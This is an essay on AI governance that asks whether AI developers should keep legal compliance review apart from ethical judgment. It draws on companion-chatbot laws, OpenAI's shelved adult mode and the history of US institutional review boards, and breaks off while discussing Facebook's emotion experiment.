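# Separating Legal Compliance Review from Ethical Judgment at AI Developers

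## What compliance review and ethical judgment each decide

Before an AI developer releases a model or adds a feature to a product, it has to decide whether the law allows the release. It also has to make an ethical judgment about whether to go ahead, given what the release is likely to do to people. New laws have made the legal question much more work to answer. Some developers now have to publish risk frameworks and report incidents, and some will soon have to assess particular products and submit to audits. A company needs staff for that work, and it may give the same staff the ethical question too.

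In a merged review, one office answers both the legal and the ethical question and gives one sign-off. In a separate review, different people answer the two questions and report separately to whoever makes the decision. The choice matters if an office that mostly checks rules becomes worse at judging harms that no rule mentions. Critics have made that complaint about institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that US rules require to approve research on human subjects.

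### One feature, two answers

Suppose a developer plans an adults-only companion mode for its chatbot. The chatbot would keep up a persona, remember earlier conversations, send a message after a quiet day and talk about its own feelings. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of existing companion products said their companions often voiced needs, which made the users feel responsible for the companions' emotional state. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him.

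A lawyer who checks the plan against US state law will find few obstacles. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, some of them not yet in effect. All twelve require the provider to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The duties to prevent emotional dependence mostly protect minors. California's SB 1119, signed that month, adds many more duties for chatbots that children use. But *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that under SB 1119, an operator that identifies minors and keeps them out need only check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

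New York's ban also applies only to users under 18. From January 1, 2027, a companion chatbot there may not suggest to a minor that it has emotions or an actual relationship with the user, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

So the lawyer's answer is yes, provided the disclosure, the crisis protocol and the age check all work. That answer is partly a prediction, because a feature that satisfies every chatbot statute can still be challenged in court under an older, broader law. ABC News also reported that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their general consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults.

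The ethical question starts from what the feature does to people, and there is some unusually direct evidence on this. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of an open model so they could raise or lower its friendliness. At high settings the model joked, disclosed things about "itself" and showed interest in a bond, while at low settings it was cold and formal. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and had them talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

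People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health did not discernibly improve. The researchers also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependency forming. They would expect one additional case for every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional and personal matters, which is what a companion mode is for.

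As a rough extrapolation, one in 23 would be about 43,000 people among a million adult users. This number calls for some caution because the pattern is a statistical profile, not a clinician's diagnosis, the comparison is with a deliberately cold chatbot, and the trial lasted a month.

Other findings conflict with these. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. The paper also suggests that companions may be a lifeline for some students in acute distress. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises a survey that linked attachment to chatbots with both higher wellbeing and a less clear sense of self.

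A reviewer who has read all this could reasonably conclude that the company should not release the feature as planned. She might keep the memory and the persona but remove the pleas for reassurance, or ask for a longer trial first. A colleague might give more weight to the benefits to lonely users and approve it. The lawyer's approval can't settle their disagreement, because the lawyer decided only whether the release was legal.

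### Three kinds of review

*Compliance review* checks whether a planned action meets the duties set by law, regulation or a binding promise, and keeps evidence that it does. *Ethical judgment* decides whether an action is acceptable given its likely effects on people, whether or not a rule addresses them. AI developers also carry out a *safety review*, which is a technical assessment of how much serious harm a model could cause and whether its safeguards are adequate.

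| | What it takes in | Standard it applies | Proof it must leave | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | The planned action and the duties that apply to it | Does the action meet each duty? | Records that a regulator, auditor or court can check | Executives can choose to run a legal risk; a regulator or court can overrule them |
| Ethical judgment | Likely effects on people, with or without a rule | Are those effects acceptable? | None, unless the company asks for it | Whoever decides on the launch |
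| Safety review | The model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards | The developer's own limits on risk, plus any that law sets | Test results and, under some rules, a written case for release | Company leadership, within whatever limits law sets |

Compliance review and ethical judgment differ greatly in the proof they leave in practice. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to meet duties under the EU's AI Act. Under its chapter on severe risks, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer keeps detailed records of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It also keeps track of its key decisions on risk so that it can show the regulator that it followed the Code. An ethical reviewer who informally talks a product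 team out of a bad idea may leave no record.

Compliance review and ethical judgment also differ in reach. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) calls alignment with law a "lower bound" that other approaches can build on. The paper is about the conduct of AI systems, not companies, but the phrase fits companies well enough. Compliance review checks whether a plan meets the legal minimum, and a plan can meet it and still be a bad one.

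### Why safety review contains ethical judgment

Much of safety review is technical. Staff test whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network, then try to defeat its safeguards. But test results don't determine how much risk is acceptable. Whether a measured rate of one extra case of apparent dependency per 23 users is too high depends on how bad the harm is, what the other 22 gain, and whether the people who bear the risk knew about it and agreed to it.

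Older industries have the same problem and have dealt with it publicly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Engineers can work out whether a design meets these figures, but they could not have derived the figures from engineering, because someone had to decide how many deaths to tolerate. In US aviation, the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than the manufacturers.

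Once a public body has set such a limit, the company's remaining work is close to compliance review, since it has to take measurements, compare them with the limit and keep records. AI developers mostly lack such limits. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers usually rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer promises to add safeguards or hold back a release. These thresholds describe what a model can do, but not how likely or severe harm would be. Developers also differ in what they compare a new model with. Some assess how much risk it adds beyond that already posed by their own previous model or a competitor's. If every developer does this, total risk can gradually rise even though each increase looks small.

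The European Code leaves this judgment with the developer as well. A company that signs it may proceed only if it finds the severe risks from its model acceptable, but the company writes and justifies the criteria and adds a safety margin it considers appropriate. It then reports its reasons to the regulator. At least one set of rules therefore already makes an ethical judgment a legal duty. This complicates any plan to put law and ethics in separate offices, because someone has to write the justification, and neither a lawyer nor an engineer can do so by professional skill alone.

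### Four senses of "separate"

Separating legal and ethical review can mean any of four arrangements, and a company can have one without the others.

*Separate documents* are the easiest form of separation to see from outside. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI (2026) pairs a Frontier Governance Framework with its Preparedness Framework. However, the same team can write both documents at the same time.

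*Separate staff* means that different people answer the two questions. They bring different training and habits, but this may change little if they all work for the same boss. For example, an ethics specialist whose bonus depends on the general counsel will probably learn to favor objections the general counsel finds useful. *Separate reporting lines* are meant to prevent this by having the two groups answer to different chains of managers, who control each reviewer's pay, budget and job.

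The European Code has a provision on lines of responsibility, but it addresses the conflict between monitoring risk and wanting to release products. In the version that Future of Life Institute hosts, a larger company can meet the Code's requirement for clear responsibilities through a set of appointments, including an executive who monitors severe risk and does not also run research or product development. The provision does not separate ethics from law, so one executive could be responsible for both and still fit that description.

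*Separate decision rights* concern who can stop or delay a launch. A company can have separate staff or advisers without giving them these rights, as OpenAI's plan for an erotic "adult mode" in ChatGPT shows. OpenAI announced the plan, for verified adults, in October 2025. In January 2026 its advisory board on wellbeing and AI unanimously opposed it, partly because the feature could foster unhealthy emotional dependence, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder summarised. OpenAI had already told the board that it intended to go ahead. The board could give its view at a meeting but had no power to block the launch.

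*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported that OpenAI shelved the feature in March and wanted long-term research on explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. By then the project had other problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists employees who doubted that the project served the company's mission, an age-prediction system that misjudged about one user in ten, and investors who saw a small upside for a large risk to the company's reputation. The article suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. Outsiders cannot tell how much the advisers' vote counted.

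### What would have to be true

The worry about merged review is really three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

The *coverage* claim is that uncovered risks go unexamined. An uncovered risk is a serious possible harm that no specific legal duty requires the developer to assess. California's SB 1119 illustrates how this could happen. It requires a risk assessment before release, which, according to Eichen and Leong, must consider several harms to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. An office that adopts this list as its own will assess risks to children carefully but may never examine risks to dependent adults. Researchers could test the claim by comparing the harms that merged and separate offices examine with the harms that the law names.

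The *attention* claim is that the adult risk stays on the list, but staff spend their time on whatever an auditor will check. SB 1119 also requires independent audits, and an auditor can spot a missing record more easily than a shallow discussion. Timesheets, budgets and job advertisements would be evidence, as would the length and quality of what an office writes about harms that nobody will audit.

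The *authority* claim is that a lawyer's approval ends the discussion, even if staff have identified the harm and studied it properly. The relevant test is how often offices change or stop plans that passed legal review but that people opposed on other grounds. If merged offices do so about as often as separate ones, the claim fails.

The opposing view is that separating ethical judgment from compliance review is dangerous because companies ignore ethics that has no legal force. On this view, a separate ethics team could lose every argument even when it is right, whereas a compliance office can delay a launch by pointing to a fine. Anthropic made a related argument about California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The company wrote that safety practices that were once voluntary now "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve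 or competition grows. Evidence for the opposing view would be a record of companies ignoring ethics reviewers' objections until a statute or a lawsuit gave them weight.

The rival claim and the coverage claim can both be true. If they are, a company that merges its reviews gives its ethics staff more power but fewer harms to consider.

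## How regulation changed research ethics boards into compliance offices

For about half a century, institutional review boards (IRBs) have both checked whether studies follow federal regulations and decided whether their risks to people are acceptable. Because the boards do both jobs, their history is a good place to look for signs of whether compliance work crowds out ethical judgment. Until the late 1990s, most boards were groups of professors who volunteered their time and knew the regulations only roughly. Then the government began to punish universities and hospitals for poor procedure, and they hired full-time staff in response.

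### From conscience to a condition of funding

In the early 1960s, the US government largely trusted the scientists it funded to treat their subjects well. In *Victims in Our Own Minds?*, the sociologist Laura Stark (2007) used the archives of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, to trace how that trust ended. Surgeon General Luther Terry thought outside researchers were not the type to make ethical missteps, because scientific peer reviewers had already vetted them. Government lawyers disagreed. "Too much has and can happen," one wrote in 1965. Stark suspects he was thinking of a cancer research scandal at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital, where patients' lawyers argued that NIH should pay because it had funded one of the doctors.

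Terry's successor, Stewart, made ethical review a condition of funding, as the lawyers had wanted, in *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation* (1966). From February 1966, an institution that wanted a Public Health Service grant for clinical research had to explain how a committee of the investigator's "institutional associates" would review his judgment. The committee had to consider the subjects' rights and welfare, the methods of obtaining their consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits. By July the policy covered all the Service's research and training grants. Institutions had to keep written records of each decision and file a general promise, called an assurance, that described how their committees worked. In December Stewart confirmed that the policy also applied to the behavioral and social sciences.

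The December document already combined law and ethics, requiring institutions to keep research within local law and give "due consideration to pertinent ethical issues". Institutions could set up separate groups to review particular areas, but nobody suggested one group for the law and another for the ethics. The policymakers did worry about independence. A memorandum quoted by the National Academies called for reviewers who were "free to assess his judgment without placing in jeopardy their own goals".

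In a letter that Stark quotes, Stewart told university leaders that "the wisdom and sound professional judgment of you and your staff" would determine what counted as good treatment of subjects. Stark argues that the federal aim was above all to spread responsibility, so that NIH would not be answerable for every study it paid for. The government needed a committee to promise that it had followed the proper procedure, and what the committee decided mattered less. The federal interest in procedure is therefore about thirty years older than the compliance offices, which counts against any account in which committees began purely as ethics bodies and only later became absorbed in paperwork.

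### Tuskegee, the 1974 rules and the Common Rule

This policy became law because of a scandal over a study it did not cover. In 1932 the Public Health Service began a study of syphilis among African American men at Tuskegee, Alabama. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, recounts that penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the men with syphilis were not offered it until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. Stewart's policy applied to grants and awards, not to the Service's own study, which continued for six years after he issued the policy.

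On May 30, 1974, shortly before Congress passed the National Research Act, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published binding rules. The department's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1974) describes them as a codification, with some changes, of policy already in its grants manual. The Act, which the president signed on July 12, made review boards a legal requirement and created a National Commission to study research ethics. According to the Commission's later report on the boards, printed in the department's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978), most of the 500 or so institutions with boards had already had them for years.

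The 1974 rules required each board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds. They could not all belong to the institution or to one profession, and no member could take part in reviewing a project in which they had a conflict of interest. The board had to judge whether a proposal was acceptable in light of the institution's commitments, the law, professional standards and community attitudes, which makes it a clear example of merged review. Yet the department regarded its rules as procedures, not an ethical code. Institutions had to supply their own statement of principles, though they could borrow an existing one.

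The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Belmont Report* (1978) filled that gap. It rests on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. In practice, these mean obtaining informed consent, weighing risks against benefits, and selecting subjects fairly. Unlike most of the Commission's reports, it made no specific recommendations for administrative action. Instead, the Commission asked the department to adopt the whole text as its policy. The principles rule out a study like Tuskegee, but they don't settle many ordinary questions, such as whether a small chance of serious harm is worse than a large chance of minor harm.

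The Commission also wanted uniform rules. Other federal agencies had copied the department's regulations with small changes of wording and extra requirements, and boards had to keep track of the differences. The department's successor and other agencies did not adopt a shared regulation, the Common Rule, until 1991. By then, a researcher's duty to behave decently had become a list of findings that a board had to make. Under the Common Rule, a board has to consider whether researchers have minimized risks, whether the benefits justify the remaining risks, whether the selection of subjects is fair, and whether consent, safety monitoring, privacy and the protection of vulnerable people are adequate. It should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's results.

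### Faculty boards and the federal crackdown

The early boards spent a lot of time on each proposal. For the National Commission, researchers at the University of Michigan studied boards at 61 institutions and interviewed about 3,900 people. Between July 1974 and June 1975, boards averaged almost an hour of meeting time per proposal. Including work outside meetings, members spent a combined average of 38 hours on each one. A typical board had 14 members and reviewed 43 proposals a year. Members therefore had plenty of time for ethical judgment, though this doesn't show that they judged well.

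Until the late 1990s, members of institutional review boards (IRBs) took their ethical duties seriously but often ignored the letter of the regulations, according to Sarah Babb's *Regulating Human Research* (2020). Babb, a sociologist who has served on Boston College's board, calls this period the "era of approximate compliance". She writes that an unpaid professor typically ran a board with one clerical assistant. Her account draws on interviews with more than fifty people, mostly current or former IRB administrators.

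They could do so with little risk, because by 1978 the department had never terminated a grant or contract over violations of the rules it issued in 1974.

Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues (2007), in *Regulating Creativity*, describe what this was like at Northwestern University, where most of them worked. The IRB had two full-time professional staff and a two-page form for new projects. It usually exempted social science research, often within about 48 hours, and in many cases did not look at student research at all.

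In the late 1990s several people were injured or died in medical studies, and the NIH office that oversaw human research gained new authority to halt an institution's funding. It soon suspended funding at Duke University Medical Center, the University of Illinois at Chicago and Virginia Commonwealth University. Relias Media's *Common compliance problems* reports that federal officials sent 269 letters to 155 institutions between October 1998 and June 2002. The letters contained 1,120 citations for failings, about nine in ten of which concerned the review boards. Only 13 of the institutions received no citations.

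Universities also had more to lose, because NIH's budget grew from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. Bledsoe and colleagues suspect that fear of losing this money drove the growth of review more than concern about abuse of subjects did. They point out that review of the social sciences tightened even though nobody had reported rising harm from their methods.

Northwestern's office grew from two professionals to 26 staff, 21 of whom supported the IRB, and the number of review panels rose from one to six. The application form grew to 12 pages for social scientists and 15 for medical researchers, and approval of even routine projects could take months. For a time the university exempted almost nothing. It later reversed much of this, and by 2007 only a small minority of social science projects needed review by a full panel. The account relies partly on its authors' memories. Many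 of them had been frustrated applicants, but several had also sat on the board or worked in its office, and other people can check the changes in staff and forms.

### How audits made documentation the product

Babb begins her explanation of the change with a weak regulator. When she visited the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which succeeded the NIH office, it had 22 employees overseeing more than ten thousand boards in the United States and abroad. The office could issue guidance but not formal precedents, so it could punish institutions for failing to comply with requirements it had not fully defined.

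In some other fields, courts define what the law requires. Employees can sue under civil rights law, for example, and employers learn from the results. The National Research Act gives research subjects no such right to sue, and lawsuits over institutional review boards (IRBs) are rare, so institutions have to learn from audits instead. Federal auditors can't set ethical precedents, so they mostly check whether a properly constituted board considered the required criteria and followed its own written policies. To pass, an institution needs a record showing that its board did this for every decision.

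Full-time administrators are better at producing such records than professors who volunteer a few hours a month, so institutions hired administrators. Because the regulator's signals were vague, institutions also adopted the most cautious reading of the rules. Babb calls this period the "era of hypercompliance". Hypercompliance was slow and expensive. She cites a 2007 survey that put the median annual cost of an IRB at an academic medical center at $781,224, with salaries the largest part. Universities then pressed their offices to work faster, and from the mid-2000s the offices standardized whatever they could. Babb calls the staff of these offices compliance professionals and the office itself a *compliance bureaucracy*, meaning a non-governmental office whose skilled staff interpret, apply and oversee government rules. She uses "bureaucracy" neutrally, to mean organized work by paid experts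 who follow written rules.

Her comparison with other fields strengthens the argument. Like research ethics boards, financial compliance offices face audits and turned to software and outside vendors to save money. Equal employment offices, which answer mainly to courts, did not. Courts tend to reward recognizable gestures of good faith and may accept the arrangements that employers have devised for themselves, a process that the sociologist Lauren Edelman calls *legal endogeneity*. AI developers face pressure from auditors under California's SB 1119 and from courts, where eight states are suing OpenAI.

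GAO's inspection data broadly fit Babb's account. In the most serious letters that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent to boards after inspections from 2010 to 2021, the most common complaints were inadequate meeting minutes and missing written procedures, neither of which is a reliable measure of a board's judgment.

But federal inspectors do sometimes examine the substance of a board's decision. GAO describes a trial at 22 sites that compared two levels of oxygen for premature babies. Babies on the lower level were less likely to develop a potentially blinding eye disorder but more likely to die. OHRP investigated the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, and found in 2013 that the consent documents its board had approved left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including the risk of death. This finding was about what parents needed to know, and better record-keeping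 would not have fixed the problem. OHRP then put its action on hold while it worked out what "reasonably foreseeable" meant. It published draft guidance in 2014 but had not finished it by January 2023. OHRP had raised a hard ethical question that it could not settle, much as Babb's account would predict.

Her account has to explain why institutions kept such large offices after the crackdown had passed. GAO counted about 2,300 boards in the United States, run by about 1,800 organizations. OHRP completed an average of seven inspections a year from 2010 to 2021. At that rate, it would need more than two centuries to visit every organization under its authority once. It imposed no restrictions on any board or institution during those twelve years. The FDA inspected about 133 times a year, but took its most serious kind of action after only 4% of inspections.

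Babb's answer is that an audit is unlikely but could be ruinous, so institutions keep spending on compliance to avoid one. A second reason is probably that the offices had by then become useful to the people who might have cut them. The offices moved studies through quickly, and their staff belonged to a national profession with its own training and careers. A new law can change how an organization reviews its work even if inspectors rarely visit, and the change can outlast the threat that caused it.

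### Which decisions moved to staff

Professional staff took over only part of the work. The table shows how, according to Babb, research institutions that built up their offices divided it.

| Decision | Faculty-run board | Board with a professional office |
|---|---|---|
| Is the study exempt from review? | Faculty | Staff |
| What should the researcher change before the board sees the study? | Faculty | Staff |
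| Can a study with no more than minimal risk go ahead? | Faculty | Often experienced staff who are also board members |
| Can a riskier study go ahead? | Full board | Full board, still mostly faculty, with some staff voting |

The board still made the hardest ethical decisions, but most others did not reach it. For example, staff approved Babb's own study as exempt, and she based her consent form and interview script on templates they had designed.

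Some of this is sensible, since an interview study with willing adults does not need an hour of discussion by fourteen people. But the staff also decide which studies count as easy, and they reshape the rest before the board meets. A professor on the board who sees only the polished application may not learn which options the researcher dropped. Bledsoe and colleagues point out that staff first ask whether a project is "research" as federal regulations define it. They ask about its risks only if the answer is yes. A project outside the definition needs no approval, however risky it is.

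A small industry grew up around these offices. The historian Zachary Schrag describes it in *Outsourcing Ethics*, his review of Babb's book for the American Association of University Professors. One nonprofit certifies IRB administrators, another organization accredits whole programs for a considerable price, and an online course certifies researchers. Schrag, who also wrote *Ethical Imperialism*, a critical history of how the boards came to govern social science, complains that the course warns researchers not to behave like Nazi doctors but doesn't explore the ethical debates in their own fields. In his view, the course gives institutions an audit trail. He also writes that administrators judge applications against standard checklists, which neither peer reviewers nor ethicists would do.

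Institutions can also pay an outside board to review their studies. In 2018 the largest for-profit board charged $1,864 per study, plus $1,076 for each principal investigator and further fees for later changes. According to GAO, boards independent of any research institution handled 25% of research on certain investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. These boards may have become good at reviewing because they do so much of it, but they also earn more when they review more. In an undercover test that GAO reported in 2009, one of three independent boards approved a study of a medical device that GAO had made up. That board later closed. Three boards are too few to establish a failure rate, but the test shows that a board can formally approve a nonsensical study.

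### What boards talk about

If documentation drives the work, boards should spend most of their time on matters that produce a document. The best evidence comes from *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (2012), for which Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 meetings at ten leading academic medical centers between 2006 and 2009. For each study under review, they identified the relevant Common Rule criteria that the application had not adequately addressed, then checked whether the board raised them.

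The boards discussed informed consent in 102 of 104 reviews, and in 92 they raised questions or asked for changes. They were much less thorough on other subjects. They did not compare risks with benefits in 52 of the 91 reviews where the application had left that comparison open. They passed over fair selection of subjects in 31 of 52 reviews and safety monitoring in 32 of 59. They less often missed minimizing risk (17 of 82), privacy (13 of 52) and vulnerable groups (7 of 55).

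The attention claim predicts this pattern. A board member can correct a consent form line by line, and an auditor can read it years later. Deciding whether a drug's likely benefit justifies its danger is harder and more central to ethical judgment.

There are other possible explanations for the lack of discussion. Members read applications before they meet, and some may have weighed the risks privately and found nothing to say. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* similarly suggests that a lack of discussion may simply mean the proposal was conventional. That objection is weaker here because Lidz and colleagues counted only criteria that the application had left unresolved. A more serious problem is that nobody recorded the same boards in 1990, so professors may have been just as focused on editing consent forms then.

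In Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz called the discussions thoughtful and serious and said they "just sometimes don't cover everything". He suggested that staff could handle consent, with the chair checking their work, and could review privacy protections against a carefully designed checklist. The board would then have more time for safety and risk. This would partly separate compliance review from ethical judgment. Contrary to the usual complaint, professional staff could protect ethical discussion by taking the checkable work out of the meeting, if the board used the time it gained.

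Stark observed board meetings at American universities and found that boards relied on "local precedents", her term for rules of thumb drawn from their own earlier cases. These precedents kept each board's decisions consistent over time, but the decisions often differed from those of other boards. In one meeting, members knew that a researcher's recruitment plan stretched the rules. A psychologist on the board argued for letting her go ahead, partly because "she's very conscientious", and the others agreed. The chair accepted that if something went wrong, they would have to apologize to the government and "get our hand slapped".

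So a merged board could still put its own judgment ahead of the rules, even after the crackdown had started. Stark says she chose boards that worked better than most, so the case shows only what was possible. It is also slightly uncomfortable for anyone who wants more ethical judgment, because the members used their freedom to help a colleague they trusted. That is close to the reasoning that Luther Terry's critics had rejected in 1965.

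### Did ethical judgment get worse?

There is little evidence that the faculty boards did better than the compliance offices, though critics of the offices often imply it. The older boards were in charge when the research scandals of the 1990s happened, and Babb argues that their volunteer system had become inadequate for a larger and more commercial research industry. Their long discussions may have reflected wisdom or just confusion about the rules.

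Babb sees advantages in the newer offices. Their full-time staff understand complicated regulations, apply them consistently and get safe studies approved sooner. Because institutions pay for the offices themselves, the system can also survive a government that dislikes regulation. She concludes that the system is "a great deal better than nothing", in a passage quoted in Edward Dove's 2020 Jotwell review of the book. She also takes some comfort from an apparent lack of biomedical research scandals in recent decades.

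Schrag is not convinced. In his AAUP review, he cites deaths of research participants in this century and trials in a dirty, overcrowded facility whose review board belonged to the spouse of one of the facility's executives. He also notes that IRB administrators told Babb they felt obliged to help their institutions avoid bad publicity. A reviewer with that aim may block a valuable study on an embarrassing topic and pay less attention to a dangerous one that nobody will write about. Counting scandals won't settle this disagreement because the count would miss any abuses that nobody discovered.

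Comparing the same boards' decisions before and after they acquired professional staff would settle the question, but no study of US boards appears to have done this. The Northwestern account compares an office before and after, but it measures staff, forms and delays, and contains much less about whether the board's ethical decisions improved or declined. Bledsoe and colleagues themselves recall cases in which panel members spotted risks that investigators had missed, but they knew of no credible assessment of whether IRB review protects people overall.

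Sixteen years later, GAO found much the same. Neither OHRP nor the FDA had assessed how well the boards protect research subjects, partly because nobody has a validated way to measure it. Academic research has not settled the question either. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found that 53% of the studies it reviewed examined boards' structures and protocols. Only 13% compared a board's performance with existing standards or legislation, and even a board that meets those standards may not protect research subjects.

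The nearest thing to a before-and-after test comes from Britain. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* evaluated a project in which staff called ethics officers gave their views on applications to research ethics committees. The committees asked for an average of 6.4 revisions per application before the project and 6.7 during it, and the share of applicants who had to revise something went from 88% to 92%. The officers recorded the committee's response to 76 ethical points, and the committee agreed with them on 72.

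This suggests that professional help need not weaken a committee, at least in the short run. The figures don't show whether the officers and members agreed because both were right or because the members deferred to the officers. The project also added advisers to committees that kept their decisions, whereas American universities had handed most decisions to an office.

Dove finds Babb's central argument convincing but thinks she may overstate how American the story is. In his experience, professional staff largely run local research ethics boards in Canada, and he says Australia may have similar cases. If so, a small regulator with a frightening penalty cannot be the whole cause. Decentralized review may produce professional offices anyway, because every institution has to interpret the rules for itself. In Britain, where the national health service organizes many committees, Dove found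 that staff were crucial but members still clearly played the central role. The growth of a compliance staff therefore does not by itself determine who makes the ethical decision.

The American offices reviewed more research than the law required. This history also goes against a simple version of the coverage claim, in which an office concerned only with the law might be expected to review as little as the law allowed. The offices extended federal rules to research without federal funding and sent harmless projects to full review. *Toward a Natural History of Ethical Censorship* calls the general trend in boards' interpretation of their remit "overwhelmingly expansive". But the offices applied the same federal criteria to all these projects, so reviewing more of them did not mean considering more kinds of harm.

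## Harms that a legally defined review leaves out

The federal criteria that review boards apply concern the people a researcher studies. Much of the harm AI research can do falls on other people, such as a job applicant whom an employer rejects using software based on a method a lab published years earlier.

### The long-range-effects clause

An institutional review board weighs a study's risks to its subjects against the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare first issued the rules for this review in 1974. Under the current section 46.111(a)(2), the board should not treat "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as risks within its responsibility.

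The 1974 version had no such limit. The National Commission proposed it in its report on review boards in the Federal Register (1978). The Commission wanted boards to count only the risks and benefits of carrying out a study. This excluded the risks of treatments that patients would receive anyway and later uses of the findings, such as in a policy affecting one part of the population.

The Commission gave no separate reason for the second exclusion. Part of the reason was probably practical, since a board can inspect a study's procedures but can only guess how others will use the results. Letting a board weigh effects on policy also creates a risk that members will block a study because its findings might help a cause they oppose.

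But the Commission wrote in the same passage that these effects might be relevant to an institution's own decision about whether to allow the research, and that the board could advise the institution's leaders. It was proposing separate reviews, with the board judging the risks to subjects and someone else judging the consequences for other people.

Only the first half of the proposal became a duty. National Academies Press' *Protecting Participants and Facilitating Social and Behavioral Sciences Research* compares the successive versions. Under a 1979 draft, boards would have had to disregard all effects of applying a study's findings, whether near or distant. The final rule restored the limit to "long-range" effects and added the example about public policy. In the accompanying notice, the Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS (1981), reported that a few commenters found the clause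 unclear and wanted it deleted, while a few others agreed with it. Today an institution's officials may still turn down a study that its board has approved, but no federal rule requires them to consider the study's wider effects first.

The clause also makes the board's comparison lopsided. The board counts the importance of the knowledge in a study's favor, and much of that importance lies in what people will later do with it. Suppose a team asks volunteers to wear sensors at work so that it can train a model to detect stress. The board can give the team credit for the chance that doctors will treat burnout earlier, but under the clause it should disregard the chance that employers will use the model to decide whom to fire.

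Deleting the clause alone would not change this, because the criteria on minimizing and justifying risk mention only risks to subjects. A board would still have no instruction to count harm to anyone else. The rules also don't define "long-range", so it is unclear how a board should treat a harm that occurs within weeks.

### Research without human subjects

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that most AI research never reaches this clause because it does not involve a "human subject". Under the federal definition, a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information, either by interacting with the person or intervening in their life, or by using private information that identifies them.

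This definition dates from 1981. The 1979 draft would have covered any identifiable information, but the final rule covered only identifiable *private* information. It also exempted studies of existing records if the records were public or if the researcher recorded nothing that could identify people. Both limits still apply, but a newer condition bars researchers who use the exemption for unidentifiable data from contacting the people or trying to re-identify them.

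A lab might download publicly posted photographs to train a face recognition model without interacting with anyone. The photographs probably aren't private information, and if a board decided that they were, the exemption for publicly available material would normally apply. The lab can therefore start work without a board weighing the risks. Bernstein and colleagues point out that even a perfectly unbiased face recognition system could help an authoritarian state track dissidents, but these rules don't require anyone to consider that risk.

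In 1981, HHS sensibly exempted studies that normally carried little or no risk so that boards could concentrate on the projects that most needed attention. If the main danger of studying old records is exposing someone's secrets, leaving out the names removes much of that danger. The exemption fits less well when the records train a system that will make decisions about other people. Federal agencies must re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years, and a broader definition could bring more datasets under review, but boards would still be concerned with the people in the data rather than the people affected by the system's decisions.

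The legal definition seems to have shaped how researchers think about ethics. When Stanford University began asking applicants for AI grants about risks to society, several wrote about risks to research participants instead, such as a robotic assistive device hurting people in laboratory tests.

### Who reviewed Facebook's emotion experiment

A study can also escape review because of who runs it. In 2014 Facebook and academic co-authors published an experiment in which the company had altered users' news feeds to see whether emotions spread from one person to another. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, people who saw fewer negative posts then used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones. The paper caused an outcry within days. Critics objected that users had agreed only to Facebook's ordinary terms of service and that no third party had reviewed the study's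 ethics.

Any harm in this case fell on the people in the experiment, which is the kind of harm review boards exist to consider, so the long-range-effects clause is not relevant. The study avoided full review on two other grounds.

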